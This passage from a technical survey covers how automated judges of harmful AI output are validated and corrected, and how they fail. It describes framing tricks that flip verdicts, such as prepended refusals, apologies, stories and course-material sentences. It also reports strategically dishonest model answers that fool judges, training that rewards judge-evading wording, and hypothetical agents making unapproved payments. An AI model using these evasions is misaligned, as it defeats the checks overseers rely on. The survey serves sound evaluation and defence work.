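| Confident passes | 9,000 | 0.4% | 300 |

Most of the labels go to the outputs that look safest, because there are so many of them that even a tiny harmful share affects the total. This audit estimates the failure rate to within about 0.8 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about three times as many labels to be as precise. The tester does not know the harmful shares in advance, so they have to get rough estimates from a small pilot sample. There is also a 30% chance that the 300 labeled outputs from the confident passes will include no harmful ones. The tester should then use the upper bound for that stratum's harmful share instead of zero.

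*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) shows why confident passes need checking. It studies Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability, in a system where a stronger model rechecks Jev's low-confidence verdicts. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. It made no confident false alarms, so all its confident errors were harmful responses that neither the stronger model nor a reviewer of flagged outputs would see.

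Lee, Moon and colleagues then used Jev's scores to train models, and had two people label 200 outputs from the end of two training runs. They chose the outputs from strata defined by the labels of Jev and a second classifier, Qwen3Guard. Of the outputs that Jev confidently classified as safe but Qwen3Guard labeled unsafe or controversial, 13% received a final human label of "harmful". Of those that both classified as safe, 0.1% did, after weighting. A second classifier can therefore help reviewers decide which outputs to check, even though most of its extra flags were false.

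A stronger judge may also miss failures if it is used for the audit. In this study, people labelled as harmful ten of the outputs that Jev had confidently passed, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. However, the two annotators never agreed that any of these outputs was harmful. Their agreement over the whole sample was only slightly better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the ten may therefore be borderline cases that could reasonably be passed.

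### Combining human and judge labels

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of judge labels. The judge labels all the outputs, and people label a random sample of them. If the judge flags a share q of all outputs and a share q_s of the sample, and people find a share h of the sample harmful, the estimate is

θ̂ = q + (h − q_s)

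The term in brackets is the amount by which the judge overstates or understates the failure rate in the sample. The method does not require separate estimates of recall and the false-positive rate.

With a poor classifier, though, this version can be worse than ignoring the classifier. Suppose the HarmBench classifier flags 16.8% of 100,000 outputs, and people label a random 1,000 of them and find 1.2% harmful. If the classifier happens to flag 17.8% of that sample, the estimate is 16.8 + 1.2 − 17.8 = 0.2%, a sixth of the rate people found. When the true rate is 1%, this estimate has about 13 times the variance of one based on the human labels alone.

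A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

θ̂ = h + λ(q − q_s)

As Fiedler shows, the best weight with plenty of judge labels is about θ(1 − θ)(r − f) / (q(1 − q)). Here that is 0.06, so PPI++ almost ignores the classifier and gives 1.1%. How much a judge can help depends on the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones, for which Shen and colleagues give the formula

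ρ² = (r − f)² θ(1 − θ) / (q(1 − q))

With unlimited judge labels, the variance falls by this fraction. In the next table, the recall stays at 97.4% and the base rate at 1%, and only the false-positive rate changes.

| False-positive rate | Reduction in variance | 1,000 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5% | about 1,050 |
| 1% | 48% | about 1,900 |
| 0.1% | 88% | about 8,500 |

When failures are rare, a judge saves little human work unless its false-positive rate is very low. A tester may be able to lower that rate by raising the judge's threshold. This will also reduce recall, but the audit sample still accounts for the harm the judge misses.

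Shen and colleagues tried to improve on PPI++ by estimating the failure rate, recall and false-positive rate together, while keeping the last two within ranges consistent with the human labels. They tested this on unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B, an older open model, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge. The mean squared error was about 9% lower than with existing methods, and over 30% lower when they also stratified by the judge's confidence and had few human labels. A 30% reduction is useful, but a tester could get about the same from 1.4 times as many labels. The method also has some bias in exchange for lower variance, and if the ranges are wrong, more data does not remove that bias.

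Prediction-powered inference also fails if the audit sample does not represent the outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a labelled set with a different base rate from the test set. The basic prediction-powered estimate was biased, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate was not, because the judge's error rates were the same in both sets. A set like Gao's, in which nearly half the outputs are harmful, can therefore be used to estimate error rates for the Rogan–Gladen formula, but not as the audit sample for a model that rarely fails.

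In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly identified Gemma as the better model but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true lead of 4.8. On mathematics questions, where the judge was better, the PPI++ interval contained the true difference. Fiedler recommends that anyone publishing corrected results also report the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when r − f is low or differs between models. For PPI++, the labeled outputs have to come from the model under test, so a developer who retrains a model needs a new audit sample.

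## Tests of harm classifiers against human labels

To correct a count of failures, a tester needs to know how often the judge is wrong. Many testers don't measure this themselves and rely on the validation published by the judge's developers. Llama Guard, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, all published between December 2023 and February 2024, each included such a validation and reported better results than earlier tools.

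### The validations of 2023 and 2024

For *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta took prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write both cooperative and refusing responses. Meta's red team, which usually tries to provoke harmful behaviour, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses using six categories of harm. The researchers trained Llama Guard on three quarters of the data and tested it on the rest. They measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes. A perfect classifier gets 1, and one that scores outputs at random gets roughly the base rate, here 0.53. Llama Guard got 0.953 on responses, compared with 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service.

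Llama Guard's score on its own test set shows that it had learned how one team applied one policy, because the same team labelled the training and test data, and the responses came from the same source. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts that other researchers had labelled with their own definition of toxicity, Llama Guard scored 0.626, which was still better than the two moderation services tested. The two scores are not directly comparable, because ToxicChat tests the judging of prompts rather than responses and has its own base rate. Llama Guard's own test set also had very few examples in some categories. It was a quarter of the full dataset, which had 96 responses about suicide and self-harm, so about 24 of those were used for testing.

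*HarmBench* (2024) introduced 510 harmful behaviours and the HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B. It also introduced three difficult tests for classifiers: responses that refuse and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request. Many earlier classifiers did badly on these tests. The HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels more closely than any existing classifier, and in Gao's recheck it was right about 90% of the time.

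At the time, many papers on jailbreaks claimed success rates near 100%. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce one claim, that translating requests into Scots Gaelic made GPT-4 comply 43% of the time, and found the answers mostly vacuous or incoherent. They blamed judges that counted any answer without a refusal as a success. Their own judge prompts a chat model to decide whether the response is a refusal and to rate how specific and convincing it is. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

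score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Five paid labellers rated four models' responses to 60 requests, made with 17 jailbreak methods, until the $2,500 budget ran out. This gave median human ratings for 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, StrongREJECT's average error was 0.077 and the HarmBench classifier's was 0.090. A search for refusal phrases had an average error of 0.58, and its ranking of the jailbreak methods was closer to the reverse of the human ranking than to the human ranking itself.

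However, most of these responses were easy to judge. OpenAI's moderation service had an average error of 0.197 over all responses and 0.761 over those that people rated above zero, so at most about 26% of the responses were rated above zero (0.197 / 0.761). On those, StrongREJECT's average error was 0.196, two and a half times its average over all responses.

### A test on outputs from attacks

In March 2026, *A Coin Flip for Safety* reported much worse results. Schwinn and colleagues gave 100 HarmBench requests to four open models (Gemma 3 1B and 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B), using five ways of eliciting output, including direct requests, Best-of-N and two versions of the GCG attack. People rated 6,642 outputs on a five-point scale, and the researchers reduced these ratings to harmful or harmless. They compared the resulting labels with the verdicts of four judges, including the HarmBench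 classifier and JailJudge, which was also designed for jailbreaks.

The main comparison used a balanced set of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful for every combination of model and attack. Random guessing would be right half the time, and many judges scored close to that. On direct requests to Llama 3.1, the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time. The base rate cannot explain the difference from Gao's 90%, because nearly half of Gao's outputs were harmful too.

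A poorly chosen threshold could produce low accuracy even if the scores were good. To rule this out, Schwinn and colleagues calculated the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama 3.1 ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, so no threshold could make it a good judge of those outputs.

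Schwinn and colleagues attribute the poor results to three differences between the outputs in earlier validations and those that attacks produce, which they call distribution shifts:

- Attack shift: attacks distort the text that a model writes.
- Model shift: each model has its own style, and the outputs of smaller models were slightly harder to judge.
- Data shift: some subjects are harder than others. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

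These shifts also interact. Direct requests were among the hardest cases for Llama 3.1, but for the larger Gemma the HarmBench classifier's accuracy on them reached 58%. Some of that difference may be chance, since each of the 20 combinations of model and attack has only 137 outputs on average, which gives each accuracy figure a margin of error of about eight percentage points. *Safer or Luckier?*, by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, independently supports the general finding that style affects judges, showing that apologetic wording can sway them.

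### How the choice of outputs affects the result

People labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged. These included few refusals, which are the easiest outputs to judge and which earlier validations had included. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would score at chance on the balanced set, because it would flag every output and be right half the time, even if it was very accurate on outputs in general.

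The labellers found 1,437 harmful outputs and 5,205 harmless ones, so StrongREJECT was right about only 22% of the outputs it flagged. (The percentages printed in the paper do not match these counts, but the size of the balanced set does, since it needs 1,373 harmful outputs.)

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) reports very different results from a comparison of six judges on two sets of human labels. One set contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of attack, with all refusals removed. People had labelled 73 of them (22%) as successful jailbreaks, the same share as in Schwinn and colleagues' human-labelled outputs. StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels on 93.0% of these responses. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed on 95.2%. Calling every response a failed jailbreak would have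 given 78% agreement, so removing refusals does not by itself reduce judges to chance.

Mu's figures imply that StrongREJECT had a recall of about 89%, a false-positive rate of about 6% and a precision of about 81%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would fall to 22% if only 1.8% of outputs were harmful. Something similar may have happened in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, because attacks such as Best-of-N can generate thousands of harmless answers to a single request. StrongREJECT could therefore have produced many false positives there even if it judged outputs as well as in Mu's test.

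The other judges most likely did so badly on the balanced set because they share many of StrongREJECT's errors, so selecting outputs with StrongREJECT collected cases that they also get wrong. A low base rate does not explain their poor results. If their errors had been independent of StrongREJECT's, they would have kept their usual accuracy on the outputs it flagged.

In the other set Mu used, which includes refusals, StrongREJECT agreed with people 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%, but the responses came from old models such as Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The developers of two of the six judges had created the two sets, so the labels may reflect their ideas of success. Mu also ran every prompted judge on the same uncensored Qwen model. This makes the comparison of methods fairer, but the results may not apply to the versions other researchers use.

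Mu's results suggest that a good judge can sort a mixed batch of responses reasonably well. The other study suggests that once a search has used a judge to select its apparent successes, a second judge may add little, so someone should read the outputs.

### When judges agree with each other

A tester without human labels may ask several judges and trust the outputs on which they agree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests this idea with a concordance score. If p is the share of judges that label an output harmful, the score is

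S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy of the votes, a measure of how evenly they are split. With four judges, a unanimous vote scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and a tie scores 0. Four wrong votes score the same as four correct ones, so a separate test is needed to determine whether agreement indicates accuracy.

Schwinn and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the average agreement among the judges and their average accuracy across the 100 requests. On several requests the judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. The researchers then measured how often each judge was right on outputs that all the other judges had got wrong. Three judges with overall accuracies of 51% to 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of these outputs. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed the same. A majority vote corrects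 independent errors but not errors that most of the judges share.

The researchers used these results to build two datasets. JudgeStressTest, which is meant for testing new judges, has 971 outputs on which at most one judge matched the human label. This selection will also include outputs that humans mislabelled, because accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raises average accuracy to 70% (the paper gives the starting figure as 57% in one place and 53% in another). But the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement, so the gain would probably be smaller on a new set of outputs. Keeping only requests that are easy to judge may also leave out the harms that are hardest to recognise.

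Judges often disagree with each other. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) takes the majority vote of three open models of very different sizes on about 280,000 responses. The three were unanimous on about 22% of them, and pairs of judges agreed between 36% and 53% of the time. If every label had two options, three judges choosing by coin flip would be unanimous 25% of the time. The 15 benchmarks test general knowledge as well as safety, so these figures don't measure disagreement about harm alone, but a majority vote among judges that agree this rarely deserves little trust.

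Agreement can also look better than it is when harm is rare. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judges from different companies agreed on 95.2% of 250 responses. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o, the share of responses on which the two judges agreed, was 95.2%. The share on which they would have agreed by chance, p_e, was about 85%, because both judges passed most responses. Kappa was 0.67. These figures imply that each judge flagged about 20 responses and that they had only about 14 of those in common.

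*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares judges on six criteria and concludes that they do poorly on advice in regulated fields such as finance and better on explicit harm such as violence. Because it uses no human labels, the comparison can show where judges disagree, and therefore where people should check them, but not which judge is right.

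### Newer judges and small validation samples

*A Coin Flip for Safety* leaves open how well the strongest chat models judge harm. *DailySafe* (2026), which tests models in everyday conversations that include images, uses Claude Opus 5.5 as its judge. In a random sample of 300 conversations, the judge agreed with a manual audit on safety 89.7% of the time and on helpfulness 88.0%. These figures imply that in 28 of the 31 conversations where the judge was wrong about safety, it was also wrong about helpfulness, so misreading a conversation probably affected both verdicts. The auditors re-examined cases where they disagreed with the judge, but they may not have checked cases where both were wrong as carefully, which would make agreement look higher. The safety agreement rate also does not show how many of the errors were missed harm.

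Qwen3Guard, a smaller trained classifier, did even better on an easier sample. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), it matched the human majority on 95 of 100 final answers. All the answers came from one model responding to StrongREJECT's requests under standard prompting, so the test did not include the shifts between models that Schwinn and colleagues describe.

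How researchers choose a test sample can hide how many harmful responses a classifier misses. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checks a GPT-4o-mini judge against human labels on 200 responses, 100 that the judge had labeled safe and 100 that it had labeled unsafe. The judge agreed with people on 93%, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful responses that it had labeled safe. It caught 99 of the 112 harmful responses in the sample, a recall of 88%. But suppose the judge flags 10% of all responses in normal use, and its safe and unsafe labels are each wrong as often as in the sample. Out of 1,000 responses, it would flag 100, of which 99 would be harmful, and pass 900, of which 117 would be harmful. Its recall would be only 46%.

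Using a judge without any validation is riskier still. In a pilot with 54 outputs, *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that a prompted judge matched the author's labels for task success 66.7% of the time, the same rate as always giving the most common label. The judge also did little or no better than this baseline on most of the other labels, including those for safety. It was one of the three models under test, so a third of the outputs it graded were its own. The sample is too small to support general conclusions about judges, but labelling 54 outputs was enough to show that this one was unsuitable.

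### Compliance, usefulness and danger

These studies use different definitions of "harmful". *HarmBench* counts a response as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, so code for a keylogger (a program that secretly records typing) counts even if it does not work. This is meant to separate how well safety training holds from how capable the model is. Souly and colleagues measure how much a response would help the person asking, so a vague or incoherent answer scores low even if the model did not refuse. They found that jailbreaks often make a model less capable, so a jailbreak can make a model more compliant but its answers less useful.

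Inan and colleagues define harm by a written policy. Under that policy, if a user says they intend to hurt themselves, any response without links to health resources is a violation, even if it is entirely supportive. Llama Guard and StrongREJECT could therefore label such a response differently without either being wrong.

The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* record whether the model was willing to comply, not whether its instructions would work. This makes the many false alarms harder to explain by a difference in criteria. StrongREJECT's criterion is stricter than the human one, because an answer that helps with a request has normally complied with it. Requiring the content to work would only have reduced the number of outputs that people labelled harmful.

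In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues found that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that look dangerous but contain subtle errors that make them harmless in practice. These answers fooled every output-only judge in the study, but simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could detect them. In *Confusion Is the Final Barrier* (2025), Yan, Sun and colleagues tested models' dangerous knowledge directly and found that it did not match their jailbreak success rates. They also found that judges tend to rely on toxic language when deciding whether an answer is harmful.

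StrongREJECT's formula offers only limited protection against false answers because it scores convincing answers higher, and a judge without knowledge of the subject can rate a false answer as convincing. A tester needs an expert or a reliable reference to tell whether instructions for making a poison would work.

Even a correct answer may add little danger if the user could easily find it elsewhere. One of HarmBench's developers spent ten minutes searching Google for each of 20 behaviours from several datasets. The searches succeeded for 50% of those from AdvBench, an older benchmark, and for none of those from HarmBench that came with specific context, such as a person's profile to use in a misleading email. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the responses would not spread dangerous information.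 A high score on their benchmark therefore shows that a model's safeguards failed, but is weak evidence that anyone gained a dangerous ability.

Compliance is the most practical criterion for most regression tests, because people can judge it without specialist knowledge and because a model that attempts a harmful task today may succeed after its next upgrade. A developer who wants to estimate the damage a model could do has to measure usefulness and danger separately.

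### When people disagree

Human labels also contain errors. If two labellers agree on 90% of outputs and make independent mistakes at the same rate, each is wrong about 5% of the time, so a perfect classifier would match either of them on only about 95% of outputs. Taking the majority label from several labellers reduces this problem when their mistakes are independent, but not when they all misunderstand the policy in the same way.

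For one of Mu's two sets, three labellers sorted 400 responses into failed, partially successful and successful jailbreaks. Their agreement was fairly strong, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the two-way comparison, Mu counted partial successes as successes. Counting them as failures would have changed some of the human labels and therefore every judge's accuracy.

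Agreement can be lower when people rate how severe a harm is. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people and two prompted judges rated 80 samples from one to five. For the models' reasoning, pairs of people gave the same rating 80.9% of the time, while a judge and a person did so 84.7% of the time. The judges were not necessarily more accurate than the people. If people's ratings scatter around a common view, a judge that stays close to that view will match each person more often than people match each other, even if the view is wrong.

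Averages can also hide a category in which the judge rarely agrees with human labels. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compares an automated judge's labels with those of one human rater. The two agreed on 35 of the 38 responses that the rater labelled as compliance and 18 of the 21 labelled as refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 labelled as "safe help". With only one rater, we can't tell how many of the other 22 responses the judge got wrong and how many a second person would also have labelled differently.

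## Verdicts that change while the harm stays the same

A judge can agree with human labels for the wrong reason. If most of the harmless answers in a test set open with an apology, a judge that checks only for apologies will be right most of the time, but it will also pass a harmful answer that begins with "Sorry". To find out what a judge responds to, experimenters take outputs that people and the judge both labeled harmful, change only the text around the harmful content, and run the judge again. Because the harmful content is still there, the judge is wrong whenever it now labels an output harmless. The share of outputs for which this happens is called the flip rate.

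### One classifier and three prompted judges

Gao ran this experiment on the 596 HarmBench outputs described earlier, using the majority of three human labels for each. The judges were the HarmBench classifier and three small open chat models, which all received the same short instruction to decide whether the response complied with the harmful request. The first four columns of figures show the judges' results on the original texts. The share flagged and the number of correct flags are calculated from Gao's precision and recall.

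| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share flagged | Correct flags | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% | 263 | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% | 175 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% | 47 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% | 16 | 100% |

The classifier flagged nearly all the harmful outputs but also many harmless ones. The chat models were usually right about the outputs they flagged, but they missed many harmful ones. People called 45% of the outputs harmful, but a paper could have reported an attack success rate of 53% or 3% for the same outputs, depending on which judge it used.

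To measure flip rates, Gao left the harmful text intact, added harmless framing in four ways, and counted a flip if any of them changed the label. Adding a refusal before the harmful text alone flipped between 39% and 88% of the chat models' correct flags, but only 0.4% of the classifier's. Two people then independently labelled 80 of the flipped outputs. They agreed on 75, and after resolving the other five, Gao counted all 80 as still harmful. In two of those five cases, the refusal had also misled one of the annotators. Gao also attacked the classifier using access to its weights, and made it pass 21 of 30 harmful outputs that it had confidently flagged.

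These figures are better evidence about three small models than about prompted judges in general. Gao worked alone, did not tune the models' instructions, and used a single dataset, which HarmBench's developers had built to validate this classifier. The 100% flip rate comes from the only 16 outputs that Qwen2.5-3B caught out of 270. Because the model flagged so few, it may have flagged those 16 by a narrow margin, so almost any change could reverse the verdict. The classifier's tendency to flag too much lowers its flip rate, since a judge that flagged every text would have a flip rate of zero.

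### Larger judges and bigger changes

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, repeated the experiment with eight judges and 600 replies, half of them harmful and half refusals. For most of the judges, they also measured how often the labels changed when the judge was given the same text again. GPT-4o-mini caught 291 of the 300 harmful replies in their original form. When a refusal was added to the front of those 291, it passed 58 of them, or 20%, although it gave inconsistent labels to only 0.5% of unchanged texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 0.4% of the replies it had caught, and Alibaba's Qwen-Plus passed 0.7%. DeepSeek's chat model passed 3.5%, but it was inconsistent on 4.8% of unchanged texts, so the refusal may have had no effect on it.

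The trained classifiers differed just as much. When an added sentence presented harmful replies as university course material, Llama Guard 4 passed 12% of those it had previously caught. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had a flip rate of at most 1.2% under every framing. Gao's contrast between robust classifiers and fragile prompted judges therefore does not hold in general, so testers have to check each judge separately.

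The flip rate depends on the judge's instructions as well as the model. GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 20% even though its prompt included instructions to judge content rather than tone and to treat a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe. A shorter prompt, which covered only specific, convincing and actionable harmful content, cut the rate to 1.7% on the same replies.

Two annotators checked 100 of the flips in this study and confirmed that 90 were errors by the judge. In the other ten, the benchmark had labelled the reply a refusal although it contained usable harmful content. The flip rate also varied by subject. With the added refusal, GPT-4o-mini's rate was 46% for disinformation and zero for malware, though only 17 replies concerned malware. A test set mostly of harmful code could therefore miss this weakness.

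Real outputs differ by more than an added sentence. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a chat model rewrite 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. New human labels for the rewritten texts matched the old ones at least 99% of the time. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories. So it must have missed at least 12 of the 44 it had caught before, or 27%. That is eight times the rate Gao found for the same classifier with added text.

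Stories also raised the share of harmful responses that ShieldGemma missed from 50% to 70%, and the share that WildGuard missed from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before but wrongly flagged more harmless responses. There were only 50 harmful responses, so two percentage points is one response, and the smaller differences could be chance. A story may also make the original instructions less clear and harder to use. A yes-or-no label would not record this, so some of the extra misses may be more reasonable than they look.

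In a separate test, Eiras and colleagues added harmless text before and after each response. WildGuard then missed all 50 harmful responses, although it had been the most accurate of the four judges on the original texts. The HarmBench classifier withstood that change, but its miss rate rose to 94% as a different addition grew longer. The classifier's low flip rate in Gao's study applies to a few short additions and may not hold for others.

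### Choosing the safer of two answers

In some evaluations, a judge picks the safer of two answers instead of labelling each one. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant studied 11 such judges, using 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts. In one test, they paired each answer with a copy that began with an apology, so the right verdict was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the copy almost every time. Command R Plus nearly always called a tie, and the smaller Command R tended to choose the original.

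That test exaggerates the problem, because any difference can decide a choice between two nearly identical texts. In a more realistic test, the two answers came from different models, and the experimenters added an apology to all the answers from one of them. This raised that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. A developer who compares two versions of a model this way could conclude that the new one is safer when it only apologises more. The order of the answers shifted win rates by up to 29 points.

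The judges agreed with the human majority 62% to 71% of the time. Larger models agreed with people more often than smaller ones from the same family, but their verdicts were not consistently less sensitive to style. A high agreement rate therefore cannot replace a test of that sensitivity.

### Consistent judges can be wrong

Testers often check a judge by running it several times on the same texts. If the labels for a text differ, at least one must be wrong, but this check can't detect an error that the judge makes every time.

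*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that two of the 16 judges tested for both consistency and bias were consistent but biased towards one answer position. The judges chose the better of two answers on general benchmarks and did not assess harm. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means that repeated runs always agree, but it favoured one position about 69% of the time when shown every pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position equally often. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and favoured one position about 62% of the time.

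A judge that labels one output at a time cannot have a position bias, but framing can mislead it just as consistently. Zhou and colleagues had Llama Guard 4 label each harmful reply three times with the course-material sentence included. Its labels were inconsistent for only 0.33% of the replies, and of the replies it had originally caught, 11.9% passed all three times. GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent labels to 10% of the replies that had a refusal in front, but taking the majority of three labels lowered its flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%.

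More votes from the same judge improve accuracy little because the judge repeats its errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled a small Qwen3 judge five times per question at a higher temperature, and a majority vote raised its accuracy from 46% to 48%.

### A check with paired texts

A tester can turn these experiments into a routine check by building a fixed set of paired texts with human labels and running the judge on the whole set whenever its version, prompt or threshold changes. For example, one pair might be an answer containing a ready-to-send scam email and the same answer with a fraud warning at the top. The judge should flag both, because the email is as usable with the warning as without it. If the tester then keeps the warning but replaces the email with advice on recognising scams, the judge should pass the new version.

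Both kinds of pair are necessary. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, describe a judge J by two numbers:

S = Pr[J(x) = J(x′)], over pairs that should get the same verdict

R = Pr[J(x) ≠ J(x′)], over pairs that should get different verdicts

A judge that flags everything has a perfect S of 1 but an R of 0. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. With thresholds set so that each judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the pairs with the same meaning, S averaged 0.945 but R only 0.319. The judges missed about two thirds of the edits that should have changed the verdict. Those edits often changed a single word, so judges should notice the removal of a whole scam email more easily. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found that 13 judges seldom changed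 their verdicts when a definition of safety differed from what they had already learned. Some pairs should therefore also keep the answer fixed and change the request or the written policy.

Even a slight change to a judge is reason to repeat the check. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm and used each with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13% to 38% across the prompts. Most of the disagreement was about copyright, where the rate varied by 40 percentage points, compared with at most about five in any other category. Zhang had no human labels and so could not tell which prompt was best. A set of pairs with known labels would help to show this.

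Telling a judge what the test is for can also change its verdicts. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told a version of DeepSeek-R1, acting as judge, that high scores would lead to the tested model's release. The share of subtly harmful responses it flagged fell from 33% to 23%. This was the largest effect among many comparisons, and the judge sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.6, so part of the drop may be chance.

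A newer or larger judge isn't always better. Yang and colleagues tested successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model as judges of general answer quality and found no reliable improvement. On two of their four datasets, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored no higher than the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

A tester comparing an old judge with a new one should look at the texts the two label differently. Suppose a new prompt changes the labels of 12 unrelated texts, correcting two and spoiling ten. If corrections and errors were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so the new prompt is probably worse on texts like these. A split at least as uneven as three to nine would happen about 15% of the time and could easily be chance. The tester should also run each judge twice on the same texts to see how many labels change when nothing has been edited.

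Even if 100 independent pairs produce no flips, the flip rate could be as high as 3%, and with fewer pairs it could be higher. A tester who keeps rewording the judge's prompt until every pair passes may end up with a prompt that works only on those pairs, so they should hold some pairs back for a final test.

### Keeping a second judge apart

Developers also use judges to improve models, for example by training a model to produce answers that a judge labels harmless. This rewards the model for being harmless, but also for any wording that makes the judge miss harm. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful, and the judge catches 80% of these when they are plainly worded but only 20% when they begin with an apology. If we ignore false alarms, the judge flags 8% of all answers while the harmful ones are plainly worded. If the model then learns only to apologise before every harmful answer,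 the judge flags 2%. The measured failure rate falls by three quarters, even though the model gives harmful answers as often as before.

The paired-text check cannot rule this out, because it covers only changes the tester thought of. In Gao's study, ordinary framing hardly affected the HarmBench classifier, but a search aimed directly at its score defeated it in most cases. Although training does not usually search a judge's weights this way, over many steps it can find weaknesses no one has listed. A search for jailbreaks can exploit the judge's false alarms instead.

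The developer therefore needs a second judge that plays no part in the training or search. In the example, a judge unaffected by apologies would still flag 8% of the answers after training. On seeing the gap between the two judges, the developer would know to have people read the outputs on which they disagree. Such a comparison helped in the training runs by Lee, Moon and colleagues described earlier.

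The second judge should have different weaknesses from the first. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the course-material sentence flipped 12% of Llama Guard 4's correct labels but only 1% of GPT-4o-mini's, so either judge could expose some of the other's errors. Another copy of the first judge would share nearly all its weaknesses, and even judges from different companies share some, as the earlier comparisons with human labels showed. The developer also has to avoid using the second judge to choose between training runs. If they train 50 versions of a model and release the one the second judge rates safest, they are selecting for that judge's errors too, and will need fresh human labels to find out how safe that version is.

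## Checks that do not need a judgement of meaning

A second judge can expose the first one's errors, but it still has to decide what a text means. Some failures can be detected without that decision. If a shop's assistant pays a refund that nobody approved, the payment appears in the shop's records whatever the assistant wrote to the customer. A program that checks the records for unapproved refunds almost never raises a false alarm, so its alarms stay reliable even when failures are rare, which is when harm classifiers perform worst.

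### Checking what an agent did

A state check compares a system before and after an agent has worked on it. Suppose a tester asks an agent to free up disk space, and puts a file of tax records in the same folder as the temporary files. After the run, a script checks that the tax file still exists and has the same contents. A similar script could test for unwanted payments by looking for new transfers in a test copy of the accounts.

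State checks can detect deleted files, payments, changed permissions and other harms that leave a lasting change where the tester knows to look. The script in the example would not detect the agent posting the tax records on a public website, because the file would still be intact. It would also miss a deletion attempt that failed because the agent lacked permission.

In a structural assertion, a program checks which tools an agent called, in what order and with what arguments. For example, an agent might send an email by calling a tool named "send_email" with a recipient, a subject and a body. A tester might assert that the agent never emails an address outside the company, or never calls "delete_file" without first asking the user. These assertions catch failed attempts as well as successful ones, and testers can apply them when they replay a recorded run.

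However, an agent that can run shell commands could delete the tax file without calling "delete_file". A state check would catch this, so it helps to use both checks. Neither can detect a threat in an email to a permitted address.

Exact checks remove the judge's errors but not the effect of chance, so testers still have to run each test many times.

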